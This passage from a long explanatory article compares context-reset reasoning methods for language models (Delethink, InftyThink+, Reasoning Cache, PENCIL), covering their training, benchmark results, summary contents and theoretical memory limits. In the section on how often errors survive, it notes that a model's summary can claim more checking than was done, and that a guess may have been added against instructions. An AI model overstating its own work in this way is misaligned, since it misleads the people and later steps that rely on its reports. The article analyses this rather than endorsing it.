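3. The software discards the reasoning and starts the next round from the question and the new summary.
4. After a chosen number of rounds, the answer from the last one counts as the final answer.

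Stopping early matters little in Reasoning Cache because an answer ends only the current round, rather than the whole attempt as in Delethink and InftyThink+. For example, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 has a context window of 262,144 tokens, but more than 99% of its reasoning traces on HMMT end within 16K tokens. Over twelve rounds, it can still reason for up to 192K tokens.

Under Reasoning Cache, unlike Delethink, accuracy can fall as the budget grows, because a later round can replace a right answer with a wrong one. Reasoning Cache also doesn't select the best answer from all the rounds, so if each round were an independent attempt, the last would be no more accurate than the first. A rise in accuracy therefore means that the summaries carry useful information from one round to the next.

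Accuracy rises with more rounds even without training. On the November 2025 HMMT, the 4B model's score went from 39.8% with one round to 56.7% with twelve, and a 30-billion-parameter model gained 12 points. Wu and colleagues' explanation is that a language model is often more likely to solve a problem when it starts from a summary of an earlier attempt than when it starts from nothing. The model was also run with its full previous response in place of a summary. It scored 50.0% when told to refine that response and 46.7% when told to verify and correct it.

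### Training one round at a time

Training is meant to make the model better at reasoning from a summary. For each problem, the model runs three rounds, and the software picks two of the summaries at random. The model then writes eight new pieces of reasoning from each chosen summary. Each piece is rewarded for its own final answer, and GRPO compares the eight that started from the same summary.

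Reasoning Cache gives each chunk its own reward, whereas Delethink and InftyThink+ share one reward among several chunks. No chunk in the update is longer than 16K tokens. All eight chunks in a group have the same question and summary, so comparing them favours the ones that use the question and summary best.

Wu and colleagues call these rewards myopic. A chunk that tries an unpromising approach or collects facts for later gets no reward unless it also reaches the right answer. They argue that this matters little on problems where each round makes steady progress, but could limit the method on very hard ones.

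The model gets no direct training in writing summaries. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers rewarded each summary by how many of the next round's attempts succeeded. A model trained only on this reward did no better than the original, and adding the reward to the usual training made the results worse. The researchers suspect the reward is too poor a signal, because even an excellent summary gets no reward if the next round can't finish the problem.

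#### The summary replay buffer

Training uses three rounds, far fewer than the twelve or more in a test, and later summaries may look different from early ones. Wu and colleagues therefore store summaries in a replay buffer, which lets the training software reuse them.

In the first pass through the problems, the model starts from scratch, and the software saves the summaries from all three rounds. In the second pass, the model starts from a saved summary and runs three more rounds, and the new summaries replace the old ones for that problem. Each pass can add three rounds of depth, so the model can practise on summaries from round six after two passes and round nine after three, without running more than three rounds at a time.

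An older version of the model wrote the stored summaries. This doesn't cause a problem here because the summary is only part of the prompt, so training doesn't adjust the probabilities of its words.

A model trained on a few rounds can work over many more at test time because every round has the same form. In round 32, the model reads a question and a summary of at most about 2,000 tokens, then writes up to 16K tokens, just as it does in round 3. Only the content of the summary can differ from what the model saw in training, and the replay buffer reduces that difference.

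### From 40% to nearly 70%

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 in this way on about 6,000 mathematics problems. They report that accuracy on the November 2025 HMMT rose from 40% to nearly 70% with 32 rounds, or about half a million test tokens. The 40% matches the original model's score after one round, so the rise combines the effects of the format, the training and the extra tokens.

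The table gives results for up to 192K tokens on the two contests and up to 256K on the other two tests. IMO-AnswerBench has rewritten Olympiad problems, and FrontierScience has new problems in physics, chemistry and biology.

| Model and method | AIME 2025 | HMMT November 2025 | IMO-AnswerBench | FrontierScience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, one context of 16K | 46.0% | 39.8% | 40.9% | 23.3% |
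| After ordinary RL, one context of 32K | 54.8% | 48.3% | 42.1% | 21.5% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, one context of 81K | 81.3% | 62.5% | 53.8% | 25.7% |
| Trained to verify its full previous response | 61.2% | 62.1% | 52.3% | 31.9% |
| Original model with Reasoning Cache | 59.4% | 56.7% | 46.3% | 29.5% |
| After ordinary RL, with Reasoning Cache | 66.0% | 60.2% | 53.4% | 33.5% |
| Trained and tested with Reasoning Cache | 74.9% | 66.3% | 58.0% | 34.1% |

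On HMMT, the format alone accounts for 17 of the 30 points. Training adds almost 10 more at 192K tokens, and the increase to 512K adds the last 3 or so. Some of the training gain would come from any reinforcement learning on the same problems, since the model with ordinary training reaches 60.2% in the same format. Compared with ordinary training, training specifically for Reasoning Cache adds about 6 points on HMMT and 9 on AIME 2025, but less than 1 on FrontierScience.

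The trained model scores 4 points higher than Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, a specialised reasoning model of the same size, on HMMT and 6 points lower on AIME 2025. The lead on HMMT could easily be noise, but the gain over the original model is much too large to be explained that way.

The replay buffer matters most in long runs. Wu and colleagues trained in two stages and used the buffer only in the second. On AIME 2025, the second stage added 2.7 points at 16K tokens and 9.4 at 192K. Without the buffer, it added only about 4 points at 192K. Three rounds per training step worked better than two or four. The researchers think that more rounds leave too little training for the first ones.

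### InftyThink+ round by round

Yan and colleagues plot InftyThink+'s accuracy on three contests (AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023) for every limit up to ten chunks, twice the training cap. The first few chunks bring the largest gains. Before reinforcement learning, accuracy soon levels off, especially on AIME. After training, accuracy is higher at every limit and keeps rising in later chunks. As with Delethink, a higher limit mainly gives unfinished attempts a chance to finish, so the curve alone doesn't show how much the summaries help.

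The training cap also affects the result. When Yan and colleagues compared caps of 3, 5 and 10, the model with a cap of 3 improved more slowly on AIME and ended lower than the other two. A cap of 10 gave the best results on MATH500. With the efficiency reward, all three lost a little accuracy, and the gap between 5 and 10 narrowed.

The likely reason is that InftyThink+ lets the model decide when to stop. With a cap of three chunks during training, the model learned to finish in about two, so allowing ten at test time changes little. Resets keep the context short, but they don't remove this learned stopping habit. Reasoning Cache avoids the problem because the software sets the number of rounds.

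The smallest cap seems to do best in the training logs, where it had the highest overall reward. Yan and colleagues attribute this mainly to the efficiency reward, but the same pattern appears in the runs without one. The logged average may count chunks instead of attempts, as in the comparison with LongCoT.

### More attempts or better use of the carryover?

Extra attempts alone can't easily explain the results for Reasoning Cache. On IMO-AnswerBench, Wu and colleagues compared one run of 256K tokens with a majority vote among 16 independent answers of 16K tokens each, for the same total. The single long run was clearly more accurate, both before and after training.

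Another test used problems that the original model had failed to solve in 256 independent attempts. With Reasoning Cache and 256K tokens per run, the original model solved 20% of them at least once in 16 runs, and the trained model solved nearly 35%. At 16K tokens per attempt, 256 attempts could use as many tokens as those 16 runs. The original model may have failed on some of the problems through bad luck, so another 256 attempts would probably solve a few. But 16 independent attempts would be unlikely to solve 20% of a set of problems that the model almost never solves.

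The model's behavior after reading a summary supports the same explanation. When the researchers used a language model to classify the reasoning, the most common strategy was checking the results in the summary, and the second most common was trying a different approach. The model ignored the summary and started over in very few chunks.

Training seems to improve the model's ability to use its own earlier work, even in forms it wasn't trained on. Wu and colleagues tested their model in a procedure it had not trained on, which repeatedly combines pairs of the model's own solutions into new ones. Without any Reasoning Cache rounds, it scored 70.2% on HMMT, compared with 66.3% for the original model and 64.8% after ordinary reinforcement learning.

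The evidence for InftyThink+ is weaker. Yan and colleagues replaced the model's summaries with ones by Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. On AIME 2024, this raised accuracy by 2.9 points before reinforcement learning and lowered it by 2.5 points afterwards. The same reversal appeared on AIME 2025 and AMC 2023, which suggests that training fits the summaries to the model that reads them, though each difference is small enough to be noise.

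In another test, R1-Distill 1.5B was given InftyThink+'s summaries and continued reasoning in one ordinary context. It did worse than InftyThink+, and summaries from after the second chunk brought it little further gain. Part of that gap may be due to R1-Distill's weaker reasoning without the extra training.

Fewer early stops and more chances to finish could explain all of Delethink's scaling without any such skill. A run with an empty or unrelated carryover could rule this out, but Aghajohari and colleagues report none. When Wu and colleagues ran Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 in Delethink's format, accuracy levelled off near the score for a single context. That model usually reaches an answer within a few chunks, and Delethink then ends the trace, so a larger budget usually didn't lengthen the reasoning.

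## What do models write into the carryover?

Accuracy curves can show that a carryover helps, but not which part of its text helps. The text itself would be better evidence, but the papers print little of it. The conference version of the Delethink paper includes two traces, and the original InftyThink paper includes an attempt with three summaries. Wu and colleagues print one complete Reasoning Cache summary and part of another. Yan and colleagues print no summaries in the InftyThink+ paper, although they have released the trained models. Most claims about what models carry over are therefore inferred from experiments that changed a carryover's size, author or timing and measured accuracy.

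### How much of the tail does Delethink need?

A Delethink carryover is the last *m* tokens of a chunk, whatever they contain. Aghajohari and colleagues varied *m* from 1K to 7K tokens in 8K contexts, with a total budget of about 44K. R1-Distill's accuracy barely changed across that range. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a larger reasoning model, did better with larger carryovers.

Changing *m* also changes the number of resets. With a 1K carryover, the model writes 7K new tokens between resets and goes through five resets in a full budget. With a 7K carryover, it writes only 1K new tokens between resets and goes through 36. After the first reset, the reasoning the model can see grows from *m* to 8K tokens in each chunk, averaging 4.5K with the smallest carryover and 7.5K with the largest. Either R1-Distill gained little from seeing more of its reasoning, or the extra resets cancelled the gain.

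R1-Distill models cope with a 1K carryover in an 8K context, but almost never finish with the same carryover in a 2K context. The 8K context leaves 7K tokens for new reasoning before the next reset, while the 2K context leaves only 1K. The room for new reasoning seems to matter more here than the amount of old reasoning.

None of this shows what the useful text contains. R1-Distill's accuracy would be flat if the last 1K tokens usually included the results it needed, or if the model could quickly recompute lost results from the question. Qwen3-30B-A3B evidently uses text further back, but that text could be a result, a plan or just the general line of argument.

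Aghajohari and colleagues write that the model learns through reinforcement learning to write a textual state sufficient for continuing after a reset. They don't support this by examining what the carryovers contain, such as by counting how often the model restates earlier results or comparing carryovers from before and after training. Their evidence is that the trained model solves problems in this format, but the untrained model does too.

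They also speculate that models can already reason this way because the human writing in their training data tends to spell out results that are used later. They further speculate that training in a limited context may lead a model to use more abstract tokens, which pack broader ideas into less space, though observing this may take large-scale reinforcement learning. There is little reason to expect it in their main configuration, because 4,096 tokens is plenty of room and the reward doesn't depend on how densely the model writes. The run with 2K contexts, where the carryover was only 1K, would be a better place to look.

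Wu and colleagues suggest that when a model has stopped making progress on a hard problem, the tail of its reasoning may not be enough to get it moving again. A summary more often prompts it to restart, check its work or try another approach. They think this may be why Delethink's accuracy levelled off when they ran it on Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. That is plausible, but Delethink also stops at the first answer, which could cause the same plateau.

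### Instructions for writing a summary

For InftyThink+'s cold start, Yan and colleagues instructed an outside model to list the key steps and important conclusions in chronological order. The list had to be as concise as possible without omitting anything important. It didn't need to give the final answer, and it couldn't include reasoning or conclusions that weren't in the text. From the second segment on, the list also had to cover the previous summary, so each new list was meant to replace the old one.

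The summariser can't reliably follow the instruction to pick out the steps that "helped to ultimately solve the problem", because it is given only unfinished reasoning. The instructions also don't cover failed approaches, plans or doubts. A summariser that followed them literally might leave out a failed approach, and the model could then repeat it in the next chunk.

Wu and colleagues ask for more context. The model must write a detailed overview of its latest attempt, which may cover the strategy, theorems, calculations, deductions and checks. It must also explain how this attempt relates to the previous one and keep any important information from the old summary.

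| | InftyThink+ | Reasoning Cache |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Bulleted list | Up to two paragraphs |
| Length limit | 1,000 tokens in the cold-start data | 2,048 tokens |
| Final answer | Not required | Allowed |
| Earlier checks | Not mentioned | Suggested as content |
| Use of the instructions | Only to create training examples | In every round |

The instructions don't reliably predict what models write. Wu and colleagues ask for summaries in the first person, but both summaries they print begin impersonally, with "In this solution, the goal is". InftyThink+'s trained model receives no summary instructions, so reinforcement learning could have changed the style of its summaries.

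The two methods also present the summary differently to the next chunk. The Reasoning Cache prompt warns that the previous attempt may be wrong and suggests verifying the solution, proving the result another way, looking for a different strategy, or continuing from where the attempt stopped. This probably helps explain why the model most often responds by checking the summary. InftyThink+ gives no such warning and places the summary at the start of the model's own response. That may make the model more likely to accept errors, though neither paper tests the effect of the warning.

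Wu and colleagues tested five versions of the summary instructions on the untrained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, asking for anything from the final answer alone to several paragraphs. Accuracy suffered with very short summaries, so the benefit doesn't come from the candidate answer alone. Accuracy was highest with two paragraphs or more, and passing on the whole previous response worked less well. The longest version included failed steps but left out arithmetic and algebra, so detailed calculations don't seem to be essential.

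A summary's content also depends on how far the reasoning got. When the researchers cut each round's limit from 16K to 8K tokens, about a fifth of the reasoning traces stopped before reaching an answer, but final accuracy hardly changed. At 4K, nearly half stopped early and accuracy fell substantially. The researchers attribute this drop to summaries that recorded only shallow progress, which encouraged the model to start again.

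### A summary with a mistake in it

The complete example from Reasoning Cache concerns a geometry problem. *ABCD* and *CEFG* are squares, with *C* on the segment *DG* and *E* on the side *BC*. The centre *O* of the circle through *A*, *E* and *G* lies on the line through *A* and *D*. The task is to find the length of *FG* when *AB* = 1. The answer is √3 − 1, or about 0.73.

The first attempt failed. Its summary contains the following:

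| Content | Type | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| *A* = (0, 0), *B* = (1, 0), *C* = (1, 1), *D* = (0, 1), *E* = (1, *e*) | Set-up | Yes |
| With the second square drawn counterclockwise, *G* = (2 − *e*, 2*e* − 1) | Result | No, *G* = (2 − *e*, 1) |
| With it drawn clockwise, *G* = (*e*, 1) | Result | Yes |
| Placing *C* on *DG* forces *e* = 1, which shrinks the second square to a point | Failed approach | Only in the clockwise case |
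| Using the position of *O* instead also leaves only *e* = 1 | Failed approach | Only in the clockwise case |
| *FG* = √2, based on "known similar problems" | Candidate answer | No |

The summary contains no plan for the next round. It includes a caveat that the candidate answer, √2, lacks a complete derivation, and it has enough information to rule that answer out. *E* lies on *BC*, which has length 1, and *CE* is a side of the second square, so *FG* can't be longer than 1, but √2 is about 1.41.

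Wu and colleagues don't print the reasoning behind this summary, so we can't tell whether the model guessed √2 during its first attempt or added the guess while summarising, which the instructions forbid.

In the next round, the model began by accepting that the earlier attempt had found only *e* = 1. It recalculated *G*, made a sign error and arrived at the same wrong point, which again led to *e* = 1. After rechecking some algebra without finding the problem, it derived *G* from a different formula, got (2 − *e*, 1), and identified the earlier value as wrong.

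With the correct point, *C* lies on *DG* for every allowed value of *e*. The condition on *O* then gives

(*e* − 1)(*e*² − 4*e* + 1) = 0

The only root that gives a real square with *E* on *BC* is *e* = 2 − √3, so *FG* = 1 − *e* = √3 − 1. The model then explicitly rejected the earlier guess of √2.

The wrong coordinates in the summary may have led the model to repeat the mistake, or the model may have made the same mistake twice independently. It recovered only because it questioned the coordinates. The cubic equation in the summary follows correctly from the wrong *G*, so checking only the later algebra would not have revealed the error.

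### How often do errors survive?

The coffee-shop problem from the original InftyThink paper is a similar case. The model carried a faulty equation forward in its summary, then spent two chunks on the contradiction before it found the right answer. Both examples end in success, but researchers choose which examples to print, so these two are weak evidence of how often models recover. The papers on InftyThink+ and Reasoning Cache don't report how many errors pass from one chunk to the next.

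Accuracy after each round shows only the net change in correct answers. The untrained model gained 17 points on HMMT over twelve rounds of Reasoning Cache, so about 17 more of every 100 attempts were right at the end than after the first round. The model could have corrected 17 wrong answers and lost no right ones, or corrected 30 and lost 13. About 43 of every 100 attempts still ended with a wrong answer. In some, the model may have carried the same error through all twelve rounds, while in others it may have kept changing its answer. A record of the answer after each round would distinguish these cases.

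The researchers also classified how the model responds to summaries. In some responses it checks the summary, and in others it explores a different strategy. A substantial fraction were classified as refinement, meaning the model repeats the earlier steps without verifying them or looking for alternatives. An early wrong answer could most easily survive in these responses.

Responses in the verification category aren't necessarily safe, because the label applies whenever the model tried to check something, even if the check failed. In the geometry example, the model recalculated *G* and at first confirmed the wrong value.

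A model can also claim more checking in its summary than it did. The second printed summary is for a problem about finding distinct square numbers that together use each nonzero digit exactly once and have the smallest possible sum. It lists 1, 9, 25, 36 and 784 as the only valid set found "after extensive trials". In the next round, the model can easily confirm that these digits fit, but the reset has deleted the trials, so it must either trust the claim or search again.

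In this case the answer is right. The smallest squares that contain a 7 and repeat no digit are 576, 729 and 784. The lowest total is 990 for a set with 576 and 855 for a set with 784, and no set with 729 works unless it includes a square above 1,000. But the summary could have included the same phrase after a careless search. Wu and colleagues tell the summariser not to add reasoning of its own, but they don't measure how often its summaries overstate the work behind them.

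### Do summaries change during training?

Yan and colleagues write that the efficiency reward leads to "more compact summaries", but they report total tokens, the number of chunks and latency, not the length of the summaries. Total tokens per answer fell by almost half on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, but fewer chunks or less reasoning could explain that even if the summaries stayed the same length. The reward depends on the number of chunks, so shortening a summary doesn't directly increase it. A longer summary could even increase the reward if it made a later chunk unnecessary.

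In Reasoning Cache, reinforcement learning updates the model only on its reasoning. But the same model writes the summaries, so training could also change their style or content. Wu and colleagues don't compare summaries from before and after training.

### Better summaries or a better match?

Yan and colleagues provide the closest evidence for a change. They replaced InftyThink+'s summaries with ones that an outside model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, wrote in the same way as it had for the cold-start data.

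| Stage | Author of the summaries | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | The model itself | 29.48% | 27.92% | 71.64% |
| | The outside model | 32.40% | 28.75% | 73.75% |
| After reinforcement learning | The model itself | 50.94% | 35.83% | 85.86% |
| | The outside model | 48.42% | 33.63% | 84.62% |

The outside summaries raised scores by an average of 2.0 points before reinforcement learning and lowered them by an average of 2.0 points afterwards. The standard error of this 3.9-point average change is about 1.6 points, based on the variance formula for avg@*k* scores and a count of 40 problems for AMC 2023. Chance in sampling the answers is therefore unlikely to explain the change, but the result comes from a single trained model.

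Yan and colleagues argue that the cold start mainly taught the model the format, and that reinforcement learning then taught it to write summaries that support its later reasoning. If they are right, the 1.5-billion-parameter model overtook a larger one at writing such summaries.

The other interpretation is that the model's summaries and its way of reading them adapted to each other. During reinforcement learning, the model practised continuing only from its own summaries, so another model's wording or choice of detail might hurt its performance even if the summaries were just as informative. This also fits the result before reinforcement learning, because at that stage the model had trained on cold-start data containing the outside model's summaries.

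Length could also be a factor. If the trained model's own summaries had grown beyond the outside model's 1,000-token limit, the replacements would have contained less information. We can't tell whether this happened without measurements of the trained model's summary lengths.

The timing experiment has a similar ambiguity. Yan and colleagues interrupted the model either every 5,000 tokens or after a random number of tokens between 3,000 and 6,000. Forced stops lowered the average score on the same three contests by less than one point before reinforcement learning and by about 2.2 points afterwards. Random stops lowered it about as much as fixed ones.

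Yan and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning made the model better at choosing when to summarise. They may be right, since a forced stop can interrupt a calculation and leave its result out of the summary. But the drop could also come from the model's lack of practice with forced stops.

A third experiment gave InftyThink+'s first four summaries to the original R1-Distill 1.5B, which did worse than InftyThink+. The number of additional problems it solved levelled off after the second summary. Yan and colleagues interpret this as evidence that a model has to learn how to continue from a summary.

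The levelling off is weak evidence for that, because the continuation could add correct answers only on problems InftyThink+ had not already solved. By the third or fourth chunk, those were mostly the hard ones, so we would expect a smaller gain even from excellent summaries. The experiment also didn't test R1-Distill continuing from the outside model's summaries, which would show whose summaries are more useful to a model trained on neither.

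Results from Reasoning Cache suggest that much of the improvement can come from the model using summaries better. Wu and colleagues trained only the reasoning that follows a summary and still got large gains, while rewarding the summaries directly made training less effective. InftyThink+ trains the summaries and the reasoning together, so its summaries may have improved too. But its experiments show only that the trained model works best with its own summaries, and a good match between how it writes summaries and how it uses them is enough to explain that.

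## On which models and tasks does a short carryover fail?

Large reasoning models solve about as many mathematics and science problems with a bounded carryover as with their full reasoning, even without training to use one. They do worse on large crosswords, where they must keep track of many answers, and small models do poorly when chunks are very short. Training or better note-taking could probably fix both failures. Other problems require remembering more than a carryover of a given size can hold, so training would not help with them at that size.

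### Large models without training

Aghajohari and colleagues ran Delethink tracing on GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model with about 120 billion parameters, and Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion. Both are far larger than the model they trained. With 16K contexts and 8K carryovers, Qwen3 matched or beat its LongCoT accuracy, and GPT-OSS almost matched its own. With 8K contexts, both models were less accurate than with LongCoT, and their accuracy rose more slowly as the budget grew. The researchers suspect that an untrained model loses track of its reasoning when the carryover gets too small, which fits their finding that Qwen3 does better with larger carryovers.

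They also checked whether resets kept the models from solving particular problems, counting a problem as solved if the model's most common answer was right. On the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond, GPT-OSS solved 161 with Delethink tracing and 159 with LongCoT, while Qwen3 solved 138 with each. On AIME, GPT-OSS solved one more problem with LongCoT in each of the two years. Qwen3 solved the same number with both formats each year, although in 2025 it solved one problem only with Delethink tracing and another only with LongCoT.

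Counting a problem as solved when most attempts are correct can hide a large drop in accuracy. A problem that a model gets right in 90% of attempts with LongCoT and 55% with Delethink tracing counts as solved in both formats. The two formats are also identical until the first reset, so attempts that end in the first chunk do not test the carryover. Qwen3's traces are considerably shorter on GPQA-Diamond than on AIME, so the close agreement between formats on GPQA-Diamond is less informative about the carryover than it looks.

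Aghajohari and colleagues write that training larger models "is not possible within our compute budget". Their results show that these models already produce plenty of correct chunked attempts for reinforcement learning to reinforce, but not how much the models would gain from that training, or whether they would gain as much as from LongCoT training. The largest models trained by reinforcement learning in the Delethink, InftyThink+ and Reasoning Cache papers have 4 billion parameters.

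### Other subjects

Trained summaries also work outside mathematics, at least on a small model. Yan and colleagues trained 1.5-billion-parameter models with reinforcement learning on mathematics alone, then tested them on PHYBench, a set of physics problems. LongCoT scored 20.1% and averaged 20,500 tokens per answer. InftyThink+ with the efficiency reward scored 29.6% and averaged 14,600 tokens, so longer reasoning can't explain its lead. Answers of that length usually take more than one chunk, so the result does test the summaries.

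The result on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, is less useful for judging whether a short carryover fails. The same InftyThink+ model scored 53.9% against LongCoT's 50.1%, but it used only 4,600 tokens on average, so most of its attempts probably ended before it wrote a summary.

### Crosswords

Aghajohari and colleagues looked for a task that would break Delethink tracing and chose crosswords from CrossWordBench. The clues stay in the prompt throughout, but the model finds the answers one by one, and each answer supplies letters for those that cross it. On 7×7 puzzles, GPT-OSS and Qwen3 did about as well with Delethink tracing as with LongCoT. On 14×14 puzzles, they did worse with Delethink tracing, although some attempts still succeeded.

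The researchers' explanation is that the grid and its filled entries can outgrow the carryover, but a rough estimate suggests that they should fit. A 14×14 grid has 196 squares, so writing it out takes about 210 tokens, at one per square plus line breaks. If the puzzle has 40 answers, listing them in the form "17 across: ocean" takes about 320 tokens, at 8 per entry. Together, the grid and the list take about 530 tokens, a small part of even a 4K carryover. Five candidate words for every clue might add another 1,000.

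The reasoning behind the answers takes up far more space than the answers themselves. Suppose the model spends 600 tokens on each clue and has a 16K context. A small puzzle with 12 answers then takes 7,200 tokens, so the model finishes before the first reset. The large puzzle takes 24,000 tokens, and the first reset deletes the oldest 8K, including about 13 answers that the model may not have repeated since.

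The clues are still in the prompt, so the model can solve those 13 again. But this takes nearly 8K tokens, which fills the new chunk, and the next reset deletes about 13 other answers. A 16K context holds the working for only about 27 answers, so a model that never writes a compact list could keep solving clues again without ever having all 40 answers in its context at once.

If these figures are roughly right, the carryover is large enough, but the untrained models don't restate their answers often enough. Writing out the grid and the list once per chunk would make the reasoning about 6% longer. Reinforcement learning could plausibly teach this habit, but that is a guess because Aghajohari and colleagues did not train a model on crosswords.

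### Very short chunks

Untrained R1-Distill models almost never finish when chunks are 2K tokens long. Aghajohari and colleagues attribute this partly to the restarted token numbering, which makes the model more likely to continue. At this chunk size, tracing caught up with LongCoT only for the 1.5-billion-parameter model on AIME with very large budgets.

Reinforcement learning directly discourages this failure because an unfinished attempt earns no reward. After training, the 4K version performed nearly as well as the 8K version, and the 2K version outperformed the original model. The 2K version was improving steadily, so longer training might have narrowed the remaining gap. Aghajohari and colleagues suggest that such short contexts could let phones and other devices with little memory run larger models.

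The size of the carryover also matters more in shorter contexts. In 4K contexts, unlike in 8K ones, the 7-billion-parameter R1-Distill model did better with larger carryovers on most tests, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model did so on AIME 2025 and GPQA-Diamond.

Yan and colleagues trained InftyThink+ with segments of up to 4K, 6K and 8K tokens. The 8K version earned the highest reward throughout training, and longer segments generally led to higher accuracy by the end. Shorter segments sometimes matched longer ones early on, but their accuracy then levelled off sooner and fluctuated more.

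This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of frequent summaries. The researchers' main setting allows five chunks, and they kept the other training settings the same. Five chunks hold 20K tokens of reasoning at 4K each and 40K at 8K each, so the shorter chunks may have done worse simply because they left less room to reason. The Delethink comparison avoids this problem by allowing more chunks when the chunks are shorter.

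### Trading time for memory

A carryover of fixed length can hold only a limited amount of information, however well the model writes it. With a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, each token can hold at most about 17 bits, so 4,096 tokens can hold at most about 70,000 bits, or 9 kilobytes, and ordinary prose holds much less.

A model can sometimes use less memory by doing more work. For example, it might be given a long list of swaps on a row of 10,000 numbered cups and asked how many cups end up where they started. The direct method is to go through the list once, keeping track of every cup. But recording one of the 10,000! possible arrangements takes about 118,000 bits, more than the carryover can hold.

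If the question includes the list of swaps, the model can instead follow one cup at a time. It then has to carry over only which cup it is following, where that cup is, how far it has read through the list, and a running count. This takes a few dozen tokens, but the model has to go through the list 10,000 times.

Li and Wang (2025), in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, prove how far this trade can go. They compare transformers with Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols in the cells of a tape. Their transformer has a fixed number of parameters and fixed numerical precision. Each new token depends only on the last *s* tokens, but the model can write for as long as it likes. For inputs of length *n*, they show that

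WINDOW[*s*(*n*)] = SPACE[*s*(*n*)], whenever *s*(*n*) ≥ *n*

The left side is the set of yes-or-no problems that such transformers can solve with a window proportional to *s*(*n*). The right side is the set that Turing machines can solve with that many cells of memory. The condition *s*(*n*) ≥ *n* ensures that the question fits in the window.

One half of the proof is simple because a Turing machine with enough memory can store the last *s* tokens, compute the next one as the transformer would, and discard the oldest.

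For the other half, Li and Wang use the window as a queue. The transformer reads the oldest token, which is about to drop out, and writes an updated version of it at the end, so the whole memory passes through the window repeatedly. A computation of *t* steps takes on the order of *t* × *s* tokens, because most of the output is copying. A Delethink model does the same on a smaller scale when it restates an old result before a reset deletes it.

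The window therefore has to grow with the memory a problem needs, not the time it takes. Li and Wang cite a 2025 theorem by Williams showing that any computation of *t* steps on a Turing machine can run in memory proportional to √(*t* log *t*). For a million steps, that is about 4,500 cells, ignoring constant factors. But the memory-saving version can take vastly longer, so the theorem is little help to a model with a limited thinking budget.

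These results also concern what some transformer could do with the right parameters. They don't show that training would find those parameters.

### A fixed window and longer inputs

Li and Wang let the window grow with the input. Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, argue that such results should not be read as describing a single deployed model, because its window has a fixed length. They find that what one fixed model can do with inputs of any length depends on how the surrounding software manages the context.

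Cui and colleagues analyse a summary method in which the software fills the window with the start of the input, has the model summarise it, and puts the summary in front of the remaining text. This cycle repeats until the model has read all of the input. Everything the system retains about the text it has read must fit into one bounded summary. The researchers show that the method therefore allows only constant-space computation, meaning that its working memory stays the same size however long the input is.

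A different rule gives the same model more memory. The software keeps the text in a queue outside the window, shows the model the front of the queue, and adds each new token at the back. The queue can be as long as the input, so the memory grows with the input.

A constant-length summary can still be thousands of tokens long, which is enough for many tasks. The theorem matters for problems whose working state keeps growing with the input, because any fixed summary length will be too short for some inputs.

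### Deleting only finished work

*PENCIL* (Yang, Srebro and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that a model can learn to manage a small memory well. In this method, the model marks the start of a sub-problem, works on it, and then marks off the answer. The software deletes the working but keeps the answer and everything that came before the sub-problem. Sub-problems can contain smaller ones, like nested function calls.

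Yang and colleagues tested this on three kinds of puzzle. In SAT, the solver must decide whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. QBF is a harder version in which the formula must hold for every value of some variables. In Einstein's puzzle, the solver uses clues about a row of houses to work out, for example, who keeps the fish. The table shows the longest context each puzzle needed, in tokens.

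| Puzzle | Keeping all the working | Deleting finished working |
|---|---|---|
| SAT, 10 variables | 13,804 | 2,507 |
| QBF, 10 variables | 151,661 | 649 |
| Einstein's puzzle, 5 houses and 5 attributes | 151,192 | 3,335 |

The saving on QBF is so large because the method tries both values of each variable in turn. The number of branches can double with every variable, but the model needs only its current path and the results of finished branches.

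Models trained with deletion were also more accurate. On formulas with 10 variables, they solved 100% of both SAT and QBF problems, while models trained on ordinary chains of thought solved 50% of the SAT problems and 73% of the QBF problems. A transformer with only 25 million parameters and a 2,048-token context solved 97% of the 5×5 Einstein puzzles.

Yang and colleagues also prove that their method can carry out a computation that takes *T* steps and uses *S* memory cells, with the number of tokens proportional to *T* and the context length proportional to *S*. This avoids the constant copying in Li and Wang's construction. Yang and colleagues describe the transformer in their proof as fixed in size, but Li and Wang classify it as needing more bits for longer inputs.

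The PENCIL models had an easier task than Delethink or InftyThink+ models. They learned by imitating the output of programs that solve these puzzles, so the programs determined what to keep and when to delete the rest. A Delethink model has to learn from its rewards what to restate, and a reset can come in the middle of a sub-problem.

### When new information keeps arriving

A mathematics question contains everything needed to answer it, so a model can in principle recompute whatever a reset deletes. But agents that search the web or write software keep receiving information from outside, such as web pages, test results and messages from users. If the swaps in the cup problem arrived one at a time and the model could not ask for them again, it could no longer follow each cup separately, and no method could guarantee the right count with a 4K carryover.

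How much a short carryover matters depends on what the task requires the model to remember. To find the largest number in a long document, a model only has to keep the largest one so far. To check whether any number occurs twice, it has to keep every different number it has read, or go back and read the document again.

A model reading a long document can't know what to save if the question comes only afterwards. When it sees the question first, it can look for relevant facts and carry only those forward, so Aghajohari and colleagues go too far when they write that reasoning without the full history "could never work in areas like long-context retrieval". Yan and colleagues cite two systems that manage context in this kind of setting: MemAgent, which uses reinforcement learning to train a memory for long texts, and ReSum, which summarises the history of a search agent.

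Cui and colleagues note that coding agents such as Gemini CLI, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code already have commands that replace part of the earlier context with a summary carryover. If the summary were such an agent's only memory, the constant-space limit would apply to the agent. But a coding agent can usually save notes to a file, reopen the source code or rerun a test. Cui and colleagues point out that if the software around a model can run Python programs, the whole system can compute anything a computer can, whatever the transformer contributes.

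With external storage, capacity is no longer the main problem, but the agent still needs the summary to find what it stored. If the summary doesn't mention that a test failed, the agent may have no reason to run the test again.

Yan and colleagues name web research and automated debugging as promising next uses for InftyThink+, but they have tested it only on self-contained questions. They expect summaries to help less when a task has no clear stages or its steps depend heavily on one another. In debugging, for instance, a summary may omit a line of program output that seems irrelevant in the first chunk but turns out, by the fifth, to explain the fault.

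## Does a context reset make later reasoning depend only on the written text?

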